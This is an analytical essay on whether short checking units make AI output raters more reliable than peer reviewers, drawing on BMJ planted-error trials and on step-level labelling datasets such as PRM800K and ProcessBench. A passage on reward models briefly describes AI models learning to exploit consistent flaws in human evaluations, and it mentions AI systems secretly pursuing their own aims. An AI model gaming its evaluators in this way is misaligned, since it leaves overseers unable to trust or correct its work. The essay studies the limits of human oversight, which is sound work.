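# Checking single steps and checking whole manuscripts: how much the size of the work explains detection of errors

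## The two kinds of checking and the claim that compares them

In peer review, a scholarly journal asks outside specialists to read a manuscript before its editors decide whether to publish it. AI companies use the term "data labelling" for paid work in which people judge a model's output so that developers can train the model on their judgements. Both jobs consist largely of looking for mistakes, but they differ a lot in how much the checker reads before giving a verdict. A reviewer assesses a whole manuscript, while a labeller often judges one short answer or one line of a mathematical solution. The *unit of checking* is the piece of work on which a checker gives one verdict.

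Researchers have measured how well reviewers detect errors by deliberately inserting errors into manuscripts. Reviewers report about a third of the major ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people can supervise AI systems by reading their output. An obvious reply is that labellers who check single steps should do much better because they have much less to read at a time. The strength of that reply depends on how much length explains the reviewers' misses, and a manuscript differs from a line of algebra in many ways besides length.

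### A trial report and an algebra solution

Suppose a medical journal sends a reviewer a paper on a trial of a new blood-pressure drug, with 4,000 words and five tables. The methods section names one main outcome, but the abstract leads with another. A results table leaves out forty patients who stopped taking the drug. The reviewer reads the paper in an evening and writes a page or two of comments for the editor, without a form that includes a question about the forty patients. To catch that problem, the reviewer has to compare two numbers several pages apart, notice that they don't match, and decide that the mismatch is worth mentioning. The reviewer's comments are an *open report*, meaning that the checker decides what to bring up and when to stop.

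*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of checking single steps, in a screenshot of the interface that labellers at OpenAI used. The problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The screen shows the answer, 14, and below it a model's solution, line by line. The solution sets the numerator to x and the denominator to 3x − 7, then goes from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. The labeller marks each line positive, negative or neutral, where neutral means that the line is valid but misleading, or a poor idea. If the model had written 5x = 6x − 7, the labeller would have needed only the line above to spot the error.

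Each line here is a *step*, and the labeller must give a verdict on every step (a *forced verdict*) up to and including the first wrong one. Lightman and colleagues chose not to collect verdicts after that point (*first-error labelling*).

### Why AI training depends on such verdicts

Asking a person about every output of a model is slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts that people would give. They then use its scores to train the first model further, or to pick the best of many attempts. When the verdicts concern single steps, the method is called *process supervision* and the second model is a *process reward model*. A fairly small number of human judgements can support a much larger amount of training this way. According to Jan Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), InstructGPT, an early OpenAI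 model trained to follow instructions, used roughly 50,000 human comparisons for some 300,000 episodes of training. But the resulting system is, in the words of Lightman and colleagues, "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

A wrong verdict therefore does more damage than letting one bad output through. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that developers both train on evaluations directly and use them to see whether their latest change helped. If the evaluations have a consistent flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, add that training on human approval removes the errors people notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those people are least likely to catch. A labeller who keeps missing one kind of error rewards the model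 for making it, whereas a journal reviewer who misses the forty patients leaves one flawed paper in the literature.

### The argument

Set out in full, the reply to the peer-review figure goes like this:

1. Peer reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in manuscripts.
2. The reviewers' unit of checking is long.
3. The units that raters of AI output judge are short.
4. Short units are easier to check than long ones.
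5. So raters are more reliable than the peer-review record suggests.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, though each piece of it is familiar.

Premise 1 is a measurement, and anyone can confirm premise 2 by counting words. Premise 3 is true for the algebra labeller and for someone who rates a one-paragraph chatbot reply. But it describes how companies have organised certain jobs, and it is false for someone who rates a forty-page report or a large change to a code base.

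Premise 4 is the assumption. It sounds too obvious to need evidence, and I suspect that's partly because

 the short things that come to mind are simple in other ways too. A line of algebra is right or wrong by rules that everyone shares. A claim in a trial report may be defensible or not depending on what the trial was for. To test premise 4, an experimenter has to keep the material the same and change only how much of it the checker sees at once.

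The step from 4 to 5 also depends on length being the main reason reviewers miss errors. If they miss the forty patients because they are unpaid and in a hurry, or because they never learned much statistics, then a short unit gives little help to a labeller who is equally hurried or untrained.

### What the measures count

Conclusion 5 also turns on the word "reliable", which covers several different quantities. Suppose a labeller checks 100 steps, with these invented results:

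| | Step contains an error | Step is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller marks it wrong | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Labeller marks it right | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Error prevalence* is the share of items that contain an error, here 10%. *Recall* is the share of known errors that the checker reports, here 8 out of 10. A *false alarm* is a report of an error where there is none, and the checker raises 4 in the 90 sound steps. *Precision* is the share of the checker's reports that are real errors, here 8 out of 12, about 67%.

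The labeller gave the correct verdict on 94 steps. A labeller who marked every step right without reading would have been correct on 90, with a recall of zero. When errors are rare, a labeller can have a high rate of correct verdicts and still miss nearly all the errors.

Prevalence also affects precision. If the same labeller, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, checks 1,000 steps of which only 10 are wrong, it still catches 8 but now raises 44 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 15%.

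*Agreement* is how often independent checkers give the same verdict. A second labeller might catch the same 8 errors, miss the same 2, and raise 4 false alarms on different steps. The two would agree on 92 steps out of 100, including the 2 errors they both missed. Agreement is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right answers, but for the same reason it can't show that the checkers are right.

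An open report leaves much of the table empty. If a reviewer doesn't mention a paragraph, the reviewer may have checked it and found it sound, skimmed it, or seen a problem and let it go. Precision is also hard to measure, because a complaint about something the experimenter did not plant may still be fair. The experimenter can cleanly count only recall on the planted errors, which is what the one-third figure measures. The difference between that figure and a labeller's 75% agreement, or 94% correct verdicts, is therefore not a measure of the benefit of short units.

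### Whether checking is easier than producing

The published debate closest to this argument is about whether checking a piece of work is easier than producing it, whereas premise 4 compares one check with another. A reviewer can miss two-thirds of a manuscript's major errors even when reviewing it is far easier than writing it. The debate is still relevant because both sides give reasons why a check is easy or hard.

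In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many attempts but checking a finished grid is trivial. Leike, who was at OpenAI in 2022, thinks this gap between solving and checking is very general. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. He extends the claim to research on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and uses peer review as part of his evidence. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes its authors more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet separate committees made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time, and agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for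 a talk or a spotlight.

Leike calls the committees' 77% agreement "much higher" than the agreement between OpenAI's own labellers, which he puts at 70–80%, but 77% is inside that range. The rates of agreement expected by chance also differ. If a conference accepts one paper in four, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, while two labellers choosing at random between a pair of answers would agree half the time. The comparison is weak evidence about length in either direction, and it doesn't support conclusion 5. It also doesn't measure recall, since two committees can agree to reject a poor paper without either of them finding what is wrong with its analysis.

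Another result in the same post fits the argument less well. With help from an OpenAI model that wrote critiques, people found 50% more flaws than they found alone, on a task that Leike describes as not hard for humans. If the additional flaws were real, the unaided labellers found at most two-thirds of the flaws. One of his guesses at the reason is that the labellers were not very careful.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the optimistic picture. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts his outlook with that of Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, whom he takes to believe that checking is generally easy. (Whether Christiano holds so strong a view is disputed.) Wentworth thinks most of the objects in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator, could have been made better at little cost, in ways he would care about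 if he knew. He doesn't know what to look for, so manufacturers have no reason to fix the problems. He expects people who delegate research to AI to be in the same position.

A keyboard is small, so if Wentworth is right about it, smallness does not make flaws easy to see. The algebra labeller, unlike the keyboard buyer, has a definite idea of what a flaw would look like. One reply in the discussion under Wentworth's post is that a good code reviewer sends back anything too tangled to follow, which leaves only the code that looks clear but isn't. That narrows the problem, but a planted error in a readable manuscript is in this remaining category. Another comment's example is a biology paper on inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsy fabrication or statistical fishing, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to establish whether its result is correct,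 and reading it in smaller pieces would not add any.

Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through the physics or look at the authors' reputations and the book's peer review. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Researchers reading a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may not have that reason with an AI system. So a rater of AI output may need to catch more than a journal reviewer does, even if the rater checks a shorter piece of work.

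Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating ordinary science fairly strong, and credits experiments and formal methods for it. He thinks the record is much weaker on questions that people can settle only by thinking, as in philosophy. By that standard, the algebra labeller has about the most favourable subject there is, and good results may be due as much to the subject as to the shortness of the lines. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of average online pieceworkers could evaluate new string theory, even if someone divided the task into many small parts.

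Leike is still an optimist, and he now has a clearer idea of where the difficulty is. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, he observes that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that much of current practice relies on this. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite much of a year's work on them.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, use "fuzzy" for tasks without clear criteria of success. They come closest to stating premise 4 when they write that dividing a hard judgement into parts is useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. They call it an open question how far that holds for AI safety research. One of their examples is how relevant a given experiment is to deciding whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. That question fits on one line,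 but experts may well disagree about the answer.

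## Planted errors in whole manuscripts

The one-third figure comes from a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, that mainly tested whether training improves reviewers. To measure this, the researchers needed manuscripts with a known number of errors, so they added errors to published papers.

### How a planted-error trial works

The experimenter picks a manuscript and lists flaws to put into it. In the blood-pressure paper described earlier, the experimenter might delete a sentence that accounts for the forty missing patients, or rewrite the abstract to lead with a more flattering outcome. Reviewers then write reports on the altered paper. Someone checks each report against the list and counts the planted errors it mentions.

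The share of planted errors that reviewers detect depends as much on how obvious the errors are as on the reviewers. Deciding whether a reviewer has found an error also takes judgement, because a comment such as "I was not fully convinced by the randomisation" may refer to the planted flaw or express a general unease.

### The BMJ trial

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, started with three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. The papers covered medical records and communication, which matter in every branch of health care, so the topics would be reasonably familiar to every reviewer. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper.

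Of the 1,256 reviewers considered, 609 agreed to take part (a later analysis counts 607). All were asked to review the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later. Reviewers had three weeks for each paper and received the journal's standard guidance. They were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study.

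Two researchers, who did not know which group a reviewer belonged to, separately counted the major errors identified in each report. Their counts matched closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Inconsistent counting therefore does not explain the low scores, although the researchers could both have applied the same overly strict rule.

The overall averages below come from a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, and the averages by group come from the 2004 report.

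| Average number of major errors reported, out of nine | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 2.58 | 2.71 | 3.0 |
| Control group | similar in all groups | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| One-day training | similar in all groups | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-teaching package | similar in all groups | 3.14 | 3.37 |

"About a third" slightly overstates the detection rate for major errors. Before any training, the reviewers reported 29% of them. The control group reported 24% on the second paper and 30% on the third, and only the trained groups clearly exceeded a third. Reviewers found a smaller share of the minor errors. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the failings of established journals, gives averages between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, or roughly one in five.

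The later averages also come from a better set of reviewers. Those who dropped out after the first paper had reported an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. More than half of the reviewers the researchers considered never joined, and nobody knows how they would have done.

The choice of paper also affected the control group's scores. Each paper contained nine major errors, but these untrained reviewers reported about a quarter more of them on the third paper than on the second, though practice may explain some of the increase. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that peer reviewers would find one-third of the major errors in any other document.

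*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review of experiments on peer review, gives average review times of 116.9 minutes for trained reviewers and 108.5 for untrained ones. So a reviewer spent nearly two hours on a paper and reported about three of its nine major errors. Schroter and colleagues found that all three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, which suggests that they were becoming less willing to do the work.

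### How many reviewers found almost nothing

An average of 2.58 could mean that nearly every reviewer found two or three errors, or that some found six and many found none. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) give conflicting figures for the weakest reviewers in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. They write in the introduction that nearly 25% of the BMJ reviewers found one error or fewer, but in the discussion that 25% found only one and a further 16% found none, which makes 41%.

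They cite the 2008 analysis for both versions, but both cannot be true of the same reviews. The published averages do not show which is correct, because the mean of 2.58 and the standard deviation of 1.9 that Houghton gives for the first paper are compatible with either version. The standard deviation does show that reviewers differed a lot, so a substantial group probably found very little, but neither 25% nor 41% is safe to rely on.

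### What training changed

On the second paper, training raised the average number of errors found by 0.8 to 1.0, a gain of more than a third over the control group, without increasing the time reviewers spent. On the third paper, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for baseline scores and multiple comparisons.

Editors also rated the quality of each review on a five-point scale. On the second paper, the self-taught group scored 2.85 and the control group 2.56. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference under 0.4 would be too small to matter to an editor, and this one was 0.29.

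The trained reviewers may not have noticed more errors. Their training covered what BMJ editors want from a review as well as how to appraise a trial, so they may simply have started to mention flaws, such as one in the randomisation, that they used to notice but leave out. Either change would raise the count of reported errors.

Later research has added little on this point. In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that compiles reviews of medical evidence, published a review of reviewer training, based on a search up to April 2022. According to its summary, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, the review covers ten trials, but only one provided evidence on error detection. In that trial of 418 reviewers, those with training found 3.25 of nine errors on average, and those without found 2.7. These are almost certainly the BMJ results for the third paper, with the two trained groups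 combined.

Cochrane estimates the gain at 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90) and rates the evidence as low-certainty. This interval excludes zero, but Schroter and colleagues found no significant difference after their adjustments, so the evidence for a lasting benefit depends on which analysis is used. Even in the more favourable analysis, trained reviewers did not report nearly six of the nine major errors.

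### Which errors reviewers report

In all three papers, the planted error that reviewers reported most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it. Random assignment is the main reason to trust such a trial, so anyone who has learned to appraise trials will check the assignment early. But Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to find errors "concerned with the context of study". If that means errors about whether the study was needed or how it fits with earlier work, a reviewer may need knowledge that isn't in the manuscript to find them.

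This unevenness matters because journals normally ask more than one person to review a paper. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting the biased randomisation and a 10% chance (an invented figure) of reporting some flaw of context. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one reports the randomisation is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. For the flaw of context, it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The extra reviewers therefore mostly report errors that one reviewer would have caught anyway.

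### Rejecting the paper without finding most of the errors

Reviewers were much better at recommending what the journal should do than at finding the errors. The researchers considered rejection the right recommendation for all three papers because the planted errors had damaged them so badly. On the second paper, 76% of the control group recommended rejection, as did 84% of those who attended the training day and 92% of the self-taught group. The control reviewers had reported an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors.

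That makes it harder to compare reviewers with people who label single steps. A labeller's score is usually the share of units judged correctly. Scored the same way, with each whole manuscript as a unit, the untrained reviewers were right about three times in four. The one-third figure is based on the separate errors within a manuscript. An algebra labeller who marks a line wrong because of one slip, but misses a second slip in the same line, still gets full marks for that line.

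The 76% overstates how well the reviewers did in one respect. Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected them all unread would have scored 100%. The trial included no sound papers, so it could not measure false alarms. Still, a reviewer who finds two serious flaws and advises against publication has done most of what the editor asked for.

### What a missing report means

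When a reviewer's report does not mention a planted error, the coder records a miss, even if the reviewer noticed the error but chose not to report it, or stopped looking after finding enough to reject the paper.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, has described doing something close to this as a reviewer in one of the BMJ's experiments. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that he had put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. Greenhalgh replied in a letter that she had been one of them and had not known that the paper was part of an experiment. She had told the journal that the paper had "a number of fatal flaws", listed three, and offered to take a closer look if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, but they never asked. She is sure that many other reviewers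 would have done the same and gone back to their day jobs.

Her account fits an earlier experiment better than the training trial, whose reviewers knew about the study and whose papers had nine major errors each. This match with Greenhalgh's letter is an inference. The earlier experiment, published by Fiona Godlee and two colleagues in 1998, tested whether reviews improve when reviewers sign their reports or do not know who wrote the paper. According to Bruce and colleagues, a single manuscript with errors went to 420 BMJ reviewers in five groups. Four groups covered the combinations of signed or anonymous reports and hidden or visible authors, and the fifth reviewed the manuscript in the usual way, unaware of any study. Bruce and colleagues count 360 reviewers in the four main groups, but only 184 appear in the analysis, so non-response was a serious problem there too. Smith's round number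 of 300 matches none of these totals.

If all three of the fatal flaws she identified were on the experimenters' list, Greenhalgh scored three out of eight, or 38%. Her letter doesn't show that she had noticed the other five, and her offer to look more closely suggests that she hadn't finished looking. The letter does show that her score reflects where she chose to stop, which she did because nothing else she might find would change the decision about the paper.

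In first-error labelling, labellers stop at the first error and aren't penalised for ignoring later steps, whereas a reviewer who does the same in a planted-error trial is scored as missing every remaining error. Some of the gap between the two kinds of checker may come from this difference in scoring.

Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. They reply that this would have affected all three groups equally. That is a good defence of their conclusion about training, which depends on the difference between the groups. But early stopping would lower the share of errors found in every group, so the one-third figure could still be too low. The argument about short units relies on that figure, which the trial was not designed to estimate.

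Stopping can explain only some of the misses, though. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, so if stopping were the main cause, they should have reported more errors. But Schroter and colleagues found in 2008 that they reported fewer errors than the reviewers who recommended rejection, so on the first paper they must have averaged below the overall 2.58. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation in any of the three papers. Some may have seen it and thought it forgivable, but most probably missed it, because a reviewer who understood that the randomisation was biased would have had a strong reason to say so before letting the paper through.

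So the figure mixes at least two kinds of failure, in unknown proportions. Asking reviewers for a verdict on every passage would recover errors they saw but didn't mention, and would make them read past the first fatal flaw. It would help less when a reviewer reads the description of the randomisation and doesn't understand what is wrong with it.

How many errors reviewers report also depends on whether they like the result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who gave each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were the same length and differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version, gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, and were more likely to recommend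 the positive version for publication. Reviewers of the positive version may have overlooked the errors or forgiven them. In either case, splitting the manuscript into shorter pieces would not obviously have helped unless the pieces also hid the result.

The most extreme figure comes from a study of errors that nobody had planted. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a trial report in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, finding about two each on average. The readers chose how long to spend on it. Some of the discrepancies were tiny. For example, the paper gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient counts for half a percentage point. A reader given only those two numbers and asked whether they were compatible could work it out with simple arithmetic.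 But that reader would have less to read and would also know what to check, so either difference could explain a better score.

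## Step-by-step labelling of mathematical solutions

People who label mathematical solutions line by line read little before each judgment and answer a specific question about each line. Researchers have collected more than a million of these judgments. But they seldom planted the errors, so they usually have no list of known errors for counting how many the labellers caught. Most published figures describe how often labellers agreed with the researchers or with each other.

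### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

The algebra solution about the fraction equal to 2/5 comes from the interface for PRM800K, the set of labels that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions to problems from MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The researchers had first trained the model to start each step on a new line, so a step was the text between two line breaks.

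The researchers withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one way of solving the problem. They supplied the correct final answer because it sometimes helps labellers resolve their own misunderstandings.

According to an appendix, the labelling instructions define a step as neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A step is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. Taken literally, these definitions make a correct step negative if its arithmetic isn't easy to check, so a negative label doesn't always mean that the labeller found a mistake.

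According to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), the dataset stores the three verdicts as 1, 0 and −1. That paper and others that train on PRM800K count both 0 and 1 as correct.

OpenAI collected the labels in two phases. In the first, which supplied about 5% of them, labellers judged several alternative continuations at each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative.

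To make the second-phase solutions hard to judge, the researchers also looked for ones that reached a wrong final answer but that their current reward model rated highly. They collected these solutions in ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. A labeller who compared a solution's final answer with the supplied one therefore usually knew that the solution contained an error, which makes the error easier to find.

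The full PRM800K dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, the researchers kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They dropped the labels used for quality control and those on steps where the labeller could not complete the task. The BMJ study, by contrast, counted the errors missed by reviewers who couldn't follow the statistics but still sent in a report.

### What the entrance test measures

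Before the second phase, each labeller had to answer 30 quality-control questions. For each question, the researchers had marked which steps could reasonably be called incorrect. They admitted labellers who agreed with these marks at least 75% of the time, or on at least 23 of the 30 questions if each counts once.

This threshold is the minimum for getting in, so the average labeller may have done much better. But because there were only 30 questions, someone whose true rate of agreement was 65% would still pass about one time in eight.

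The researchers kept testing labellers after admitting them. In each round they mixed another 10 to 20 problems with known labels into the work, removed labellers whose quality had slipped too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. These hidden problems are the closest the project came to planted errors, and the results could have shown what share of known errors the labellers caught. But Lightman and colleagues report neither recall nor average agreement for their labellers.

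"Let's Verify Step by Step" tests its labels indirectly, by training a reward model on them and using it to choose among many attempts at each problem. The chosen attempt had the right final answer for 78% of the test problems. The labels therefore contain a lot of correct information, but the result doesn't show how many errors the labellers missed. A model trained on 800,000 labels can average out many of the misses if they are random, but not if nearly every labeller overlooks the same kind of error.

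### Two raters on grade-school problems

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), reports enough to show how far two labellers differed. It used GSM8K, a set of word problems for grade-school children. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a "major mistake", meaning that the step stated something incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right answer.

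For training, the researchers had annotators label 20% of the solutions twice. They then discarded the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had called ambiguous. This removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

Their evaluation of ten models is more revealing. For each model, they took 200 problems that it had answered correctly and had two raters look for mistakes in the working. For the model with the most mistakes, at least one rater reported a major mistake in 31.7% of solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. So in three-quarters of the solutions where either rater reported a major mistake, the other reported none.

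For the model that made the fewest mistakes, at least one rater faulted 6.8% of the solutions, but the two raters never faulted the same one. They agreed on the other 93.2%, which neither faulted. Across the ten models, both raters faulted between 0% and 31% of the solutions that at least one of them had faulted.

These figures allow a rough estimate of recall. Suppose each rater catches a share *r* of the flawed solutions, the two work independently, and neither raises false alarms. The share that both fault is then *r*², so dividing the overlap by one rater's average count gives *r*. For the model with the most mistakes, this is 7.9 / 19.8, or 40%, which isn't far above the third that the BMJ reviewers caught.

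The estimate could be too low or too high. Some reports were probably false alarms, which reduce the overlap without showing that anybody missed an error. But if both raters tend to notice the same easy errors, the true recall is below 40%.

The flaws were also unusually subtle, because every solution the raters judged had the right final answer. In one example, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the question is how many he uses every 2 days. The model's solution includes the claim that there are "2 days in a day", but correctly multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. Uesato and colleagues count this claim as a reasoning error, though a rater could reasonably take it for a slip of wording. Even when the sentence is short and the arithmetic is trivial, raters have to decide how bad a sentence must be to count as a major mistake.

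### A solution from ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later set of expert labels, shows more about where disagreement arises. It tests whether AI models can find errors in mathematical reasoning, using 3,400 solutions written by models. In each solution, human experts marked the earliest step that contains an error, or recorded that there is none.

One problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model's solution begins like this, with the steps numbered from zero as in the dataset:

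- Step 0: the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: the cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: the cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The stored label is 2. The identity in that step has the wrong sign, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. An annotator can confirm this by trying θ = 30°, which gives about 0.87 on one side and −0.87 on the other. The correct solution uses cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives cos 208° = cos 152°, so *n* is 152.

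This is close to the ideal case for someone checking single steps. The false statement is on the page, a single substitution refutes it, and anyone who notices the error would place it in the same step. Step 3 is harder to classify because its claim about the cosine is true, but it uses a number that should not be there.

### How often the experts agreed

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, and had passed an examination and completed a tutorial. At first they worked without reference solutions. They told the researchers that they became hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, even though they only had to find errors in somebody else's solution. This made them slower and less accurate, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions and answers, and told them to keep checking each step.

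That change is evidence that a labeller has to understand more than the step itself. A line in an olympiad proof may take ten seconds to read, but a labeller may be unable to tell whether it is justified without knowing how such a proof can proceed.

Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution once three agreed. The table gives the results for the solutions they kept. The two harder sources, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, are collections of competition and olympiad problems.

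| Source of problems | Average steps, erroneous solutions | First three experts agreed | Average steps, correct solutions | First three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 66.7% | 5.1 | 95.9% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 59.4% | 6.0 | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 8.7 | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 47.8% | 7.4 | 80.1% |

Even on grade-school problems, three experts who had a reference solution agreed on where the first error was only two-thirds of the time.

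The agreement figures would be lower if the researchers had not discarded the solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 solutions that remain. They can have agreed on practically none of the discarded ones, because their agreement would have kept a solution in, so their agreement rate across all solutions is roughly 46%.

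The discarded solutions were probably not a random sample either. Suppose every expert had the same chance of picking the eventual label on every erroneous Omni-MATH solution. That chance would have to be about 76% to produce unanimous first verdicts on 47.8% of the kept solutions. At 76%, three out of five experts would nearly always agree in the end, and the researchers would have discarded only about 10% of solutions. The actual discard rate was three times as high, although it also covers the easier problems. So some solutions must have been much harder to judge than others, and those are the ones most likely to be missing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may involve particularly challenging problems.

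In another respect, the figures make the experts look worse than they were, because agreeing on the location of the first error is a strict test. A solution with eight steps has nine possible answers, counting "no error", so three people guessing at random would all agree one time in 81. If they only had to say whether the solution contained an error, they would all agree one time in four.

Three experts may also agree that a proof fails but disagree about where. Suppose a proof introduces a quantity in step 2 without showing that it is positive, then divides by it in step 5. One expert puts the error at step 2, where the condition should have appeared, and another at step 5, where the proof first relies on it. Both found the error, but the table counts this as disagreement. Correct solutions have no error to locate, which may account for much of the gap between the two agreement columns.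 The published percentages don't separate disputes about location from overlooked errors.

### Difficulty apart from length

Agreement falls from the top of the table to the bottom while the solutions mostly get longer, so length could explain part of the drop. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because erroneous solutions average less than two steps more for Omni-MATH (8.6) than for MATH (6.8), while agreement drops by nearly twelve percentage points.

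The two olympiad-level sources make a better comparison. Omni-MATH solutions are slightly shorter than OlympiadBench solutions when they are wrong, and more than a step shorter when they are right. The experts agreed less often on the Omni-MATH solutions in both cases. If the number of steps were the deciding factor, they would have agreed more often on these shorter solutions.

This comparison between collections of problems was not designed as an experiment. The number of steps also measures length only roughly, because a step in an olympiad proof may contain more words or claims than a step in a grade-school sum. But the experts' explanation of their hesitation also points to difficulty. They were unsure of the correct approach, and shorter solutions would not have helped them identify it.

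On hard problems, a correct final answer is also weaker evidence that every step is right. Among solutions with the right answer, the experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. PRM800K labellers could see the answer, but it would have helped them much less if their problems had been as hard as those in Omni-MATH.

### Where a step begins and what follows an error

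All these figures depend on what the researchers counted as a step. In PRM800K, each new line in the model's solution began a new step. Zheng and colleagues used solutions from twelve models, some of which split their text into many short fragments and others into long paragraphs with several pieces of reasoning. They removed all the line breaks and had a model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide the text into logically complete steps. It altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

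In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same model to divide solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology into an average of 20.8 steps each. They put the average for ProcessBench at 7.1. Harder problems and different models explain some of the difference, but the amount of work in a step also varies between datasets. Step size also affects whether experts agree on where an error is. If the researchers merged steps 2 to 5 of the proof above into one, the two experts would agree on the location without having understood the proof any better.

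Datasets also differ in how they treat the steps after an error, such as step 3 of the cosine solution. In PRM800K's second phase these steps get no label, and in ProcessBench the experts mark only the earliest error. Zheng and colleagues explain that after an error it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict olympiad marker might. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), on reasoning about sound recordings, has a finer rule. A later step is wrong if it relies on the earlier error, and correct if it doesn't rely on the error or corrects it.

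The choice to stop labelling at a mistake matters more than it did in 2023, because models have become better at correcting their errors. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise PRM800K on this ground in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. A current reasoning model may make a mistake and correct it three lines later, but a labeller who stops at the mistake never records the correction. They train a reward model to estimate the probability that each step breaks a sound argument and the probability that it repairs a broken one. PRM800K can teach the model about breaks but has almost no labelled repairs, so they also train on whether each complete solution reached a correct answer.

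Many of the first errors in ProcessBench come early, often within the first four steps for the GSM8K and MATH problems, so a labeller who stops at the first error may have checked only a small part of the solution.

### Expert labels on harder problems

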